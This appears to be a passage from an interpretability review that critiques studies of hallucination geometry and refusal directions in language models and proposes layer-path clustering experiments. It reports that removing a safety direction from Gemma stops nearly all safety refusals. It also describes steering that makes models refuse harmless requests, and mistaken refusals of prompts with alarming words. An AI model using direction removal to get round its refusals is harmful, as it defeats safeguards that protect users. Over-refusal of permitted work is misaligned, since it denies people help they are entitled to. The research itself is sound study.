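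Cherukuri and Varshney argue that the type of task determines the geometry, with factual questions easier to separate than misconceptions. But in the two largest models, misconceptions were easier to separate, with an AUROC of 0.94 for both models on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.57 and 0.70 on HaluEval's short factual questions.

They also moved the hidden states of factual answers towards the average hallucinated state and found that the probability of hallucination rose. But they measured that probability with a classifier they had trained to distinguish hallucinated states from factual ones, so the move should raise the classifier's score even if the text stays true.

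### A search that found no obvious pattern

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, clustered hidden states without a theory of what the groups should be. They gave models false claims with and without a fabricated citation. Another language model labelled the responses, and by its labels, adding a randomly chosen citation raised the hallucination rate from 24% to 64% in GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 53% in Mistral-7B.

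They clustered the hidden state at each layer as a separate item. They kept the five layers of each hallucinated response where attention correlated most with the hallucinated tokens, and all 32 layers of the other responses. They reduced the states to 100 principal components, ran k-means, and chose the number of clusters that came closest to separating hallucinations from other responses. The points formed a horn shape that followed the layers, and the clusters showed no obvious pattern, although two had slightly more hallucinations than the rest.

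This is weak evidence against separate routes, because the method was unlikely to find them. Treating each layer as a separate item discards the path, so the clusters would mostly correspond to stages that all runs pass through. The uneven choice of layers could also make hallucinations look more common at some depths, even if nothing in the hidden states distinguished them.

A better experiment would test each false claim with and without its citation, as with the hint in the multiple-choice experiment. Some claims may mislead a model only when a citation supports them, while others may mislead it either way. Researchers could then take only the runs with a citation, cluster the paths that end in a false answer, and check whether the clusters match these two groups. Every run would contain a citation, so its presence could not explain the clusters.

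### Eleven kinds of refusal

Research on refusal mostly studies *directions* in the space of hidden states. A refusal direction is usually the average state for requests that call for a refusal minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier work suggested that one such direction controls refusal in general. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, requests too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. They computed each direction from 32 prompts of each kind, using the hidden states at a single token just before the reply.

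In Gemma-2-9B, directions from different samples of the same category had average cosine similarities above 0.95, while those from different categories typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Hierarchical clustering split the categories into two groups. Seven concern safety and policy, and the other four cover requests that a model cannot properly answer, for example because information is missing.

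The typical cosine of 0.5 between two categories' directions has a simple geometric reading. Ten of the 11 directions start from averages over the same pool of harmless requests. If two categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless requests, the three averages form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. The typical value therefore means only that the categories are about equally far from each other and from the harmless requests. It doesn't mean that they share half of something, and it is compatible with one refusal mechanism or with several.

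Joad and colleagues also tested whether the subjects of the prompts could explain the differences. This is less likely because every category covered many subjects. They then rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different reason for refusal. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewritings had little effect, with changes between −3 and +7.

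### One effect from many directions

When Joad and colleagues added a direction to the hidden states, the models refused more requests, including harmless ones. At the highest strength, Gemma refused about 90% or more of both kinds whichever direction they used. But when a model refuses nearly everything, there is little room for the directions to differ. At 60% of that strength, the safety and policy directions led Gemma to refuse 96 to 100% of the harmless requests, while the other four led it to refuse 47 to 71%. (The researchers had chosen the harmless requests so that Gemma refused half of them without any intervention.)

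The directions also changed the reason the model gave for refusing. With one direction, Gemma answered a question about stealing money by explaining that an AI cannot steal. With another, it replied that stealing is illegal and immoral. Refusals that give different reasons may be better treated as different outcomes. The states just before the reply probably reflect the words the model is about to write, so a search for different routes should compare refusals that give the same reason.

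Joad and colleagues attribute the common effect to a shared core of features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state by a few active features out of many thousands. For each category they listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal, and they report that all 11 lists share 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer. These figures must be too high, because some pairs of lists share fewer than 790 features. The overlap is still large, but we would expect that whether different routes had merged before this token or there had only ever been one.

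Removing directions partly tests whether safety refusals and refusals of unanswerable requests have separate mechanisms. In Gemma, removing a general safety direction stopped nearly all safety refusals but left many refusals of unanswerable requests, so the latter seem to depend on something else as well. A double dissociation would also require a direction whose removal stops mainly the refusals of unanswerable requests. None of Gemma's category directions had this effect when removed. Some of Llama's did, but removing Llama's general safety direction affected both kinds of refusal. The Llama test may also have included requests that the model would have answered even with no direction removed.

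### Why several directions need not mean several routes

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, go further and conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Instead of subtracting averages, they searched for directions that influence whether the model refuses. They found sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ for which every combination

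$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

also influences refusal, as long as at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. They call such a region a *concept cone*. They also show that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, since an intervention on one can affect another in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that do not affect each other in this way, and found several.

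A single mechanism can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model refuses whenever $x + y > 1$, and that $x = y = 0.8$ for every request it refuses. Raising $x$, $y$ or any mixture of the two makes a refusal more likely, so these directions form a cone. Setting either one to zero stops the refusal, because the sum falls to 0.8. Changing $x$ doesn't affect $y$, so the two directions are independent. But the model has only one rule, and every refusal depends on both numbers.

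Several routes can also lead to a single direction. If separate routes for alarming words and harmful subjects merge into one refusal signal, measuring it in a late layer will reveal only one direction. The number of directions can therefore be higher or lower than the number of routes.

A direction also differs from a route, because it shows what can change the model's behaviour, while a route describes what happened in a particular run. To infer separate routes from separate directions, we would have to show that some refusals depend on one direction and others on another. A search for effective directions could also find one that works through a mechanism that is inactive in ordinary runs, as Liu and Chen demonstrated with planted pathways.

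### Path data that could separate routes to refusal

These hallucination and refusal studies group prompts, single states or average directions, and none of them clusters whole paths. The hint experiment, which concerns a form of sycophancy, compared motivated and aligned answers, but the researchers had labelled those groups in advance.

An appendix by Joad and colleagues suggests where to look for different routes to refusal. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and one data set contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "annihilate" bed bugs. Joad and colleagues computed one direction from answered to refused harmless requests, and another from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones. The cosine between the two was only about 0.1, although repeated estimates of each direction agreed well (0.77 and 0.92).

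Mistaken refusals may therefore arise through a different mechanism from justified ones. But the second direction also reflects the difference between harmless and harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. If harmfulness dominates the second direction, the cosine would be low even if one mechanism produced both kinds of refusal.

Layer paths could help decide between these explanations. We could collect several hundred refusals that give the same reason, half for harmless requests with alarming words and half for harmful requests in neutral words. Both kinds of request would use the same set of templates. For each refusal, we would record the layer paths at the last token of the instruction and at the template tokens that follow, because groups visible at one token may disappear at the next. We would then subtract the average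 path of similar requests that the model answers, and cluster the remainders without using the labels.

If two routes merge, the paths should form two groups in the earlier or middle layers and come together before the reply. If the groups differ only in harmfulness, similar groups should appear among requests that the model answers, so we would need to cluster those too. The model refuses some requests in only some samples, and these would provide token paths with the wording held constant. If the groups also appeared with new templates and were clearer than in a smooth null model, we would next test them for a double dissociation.
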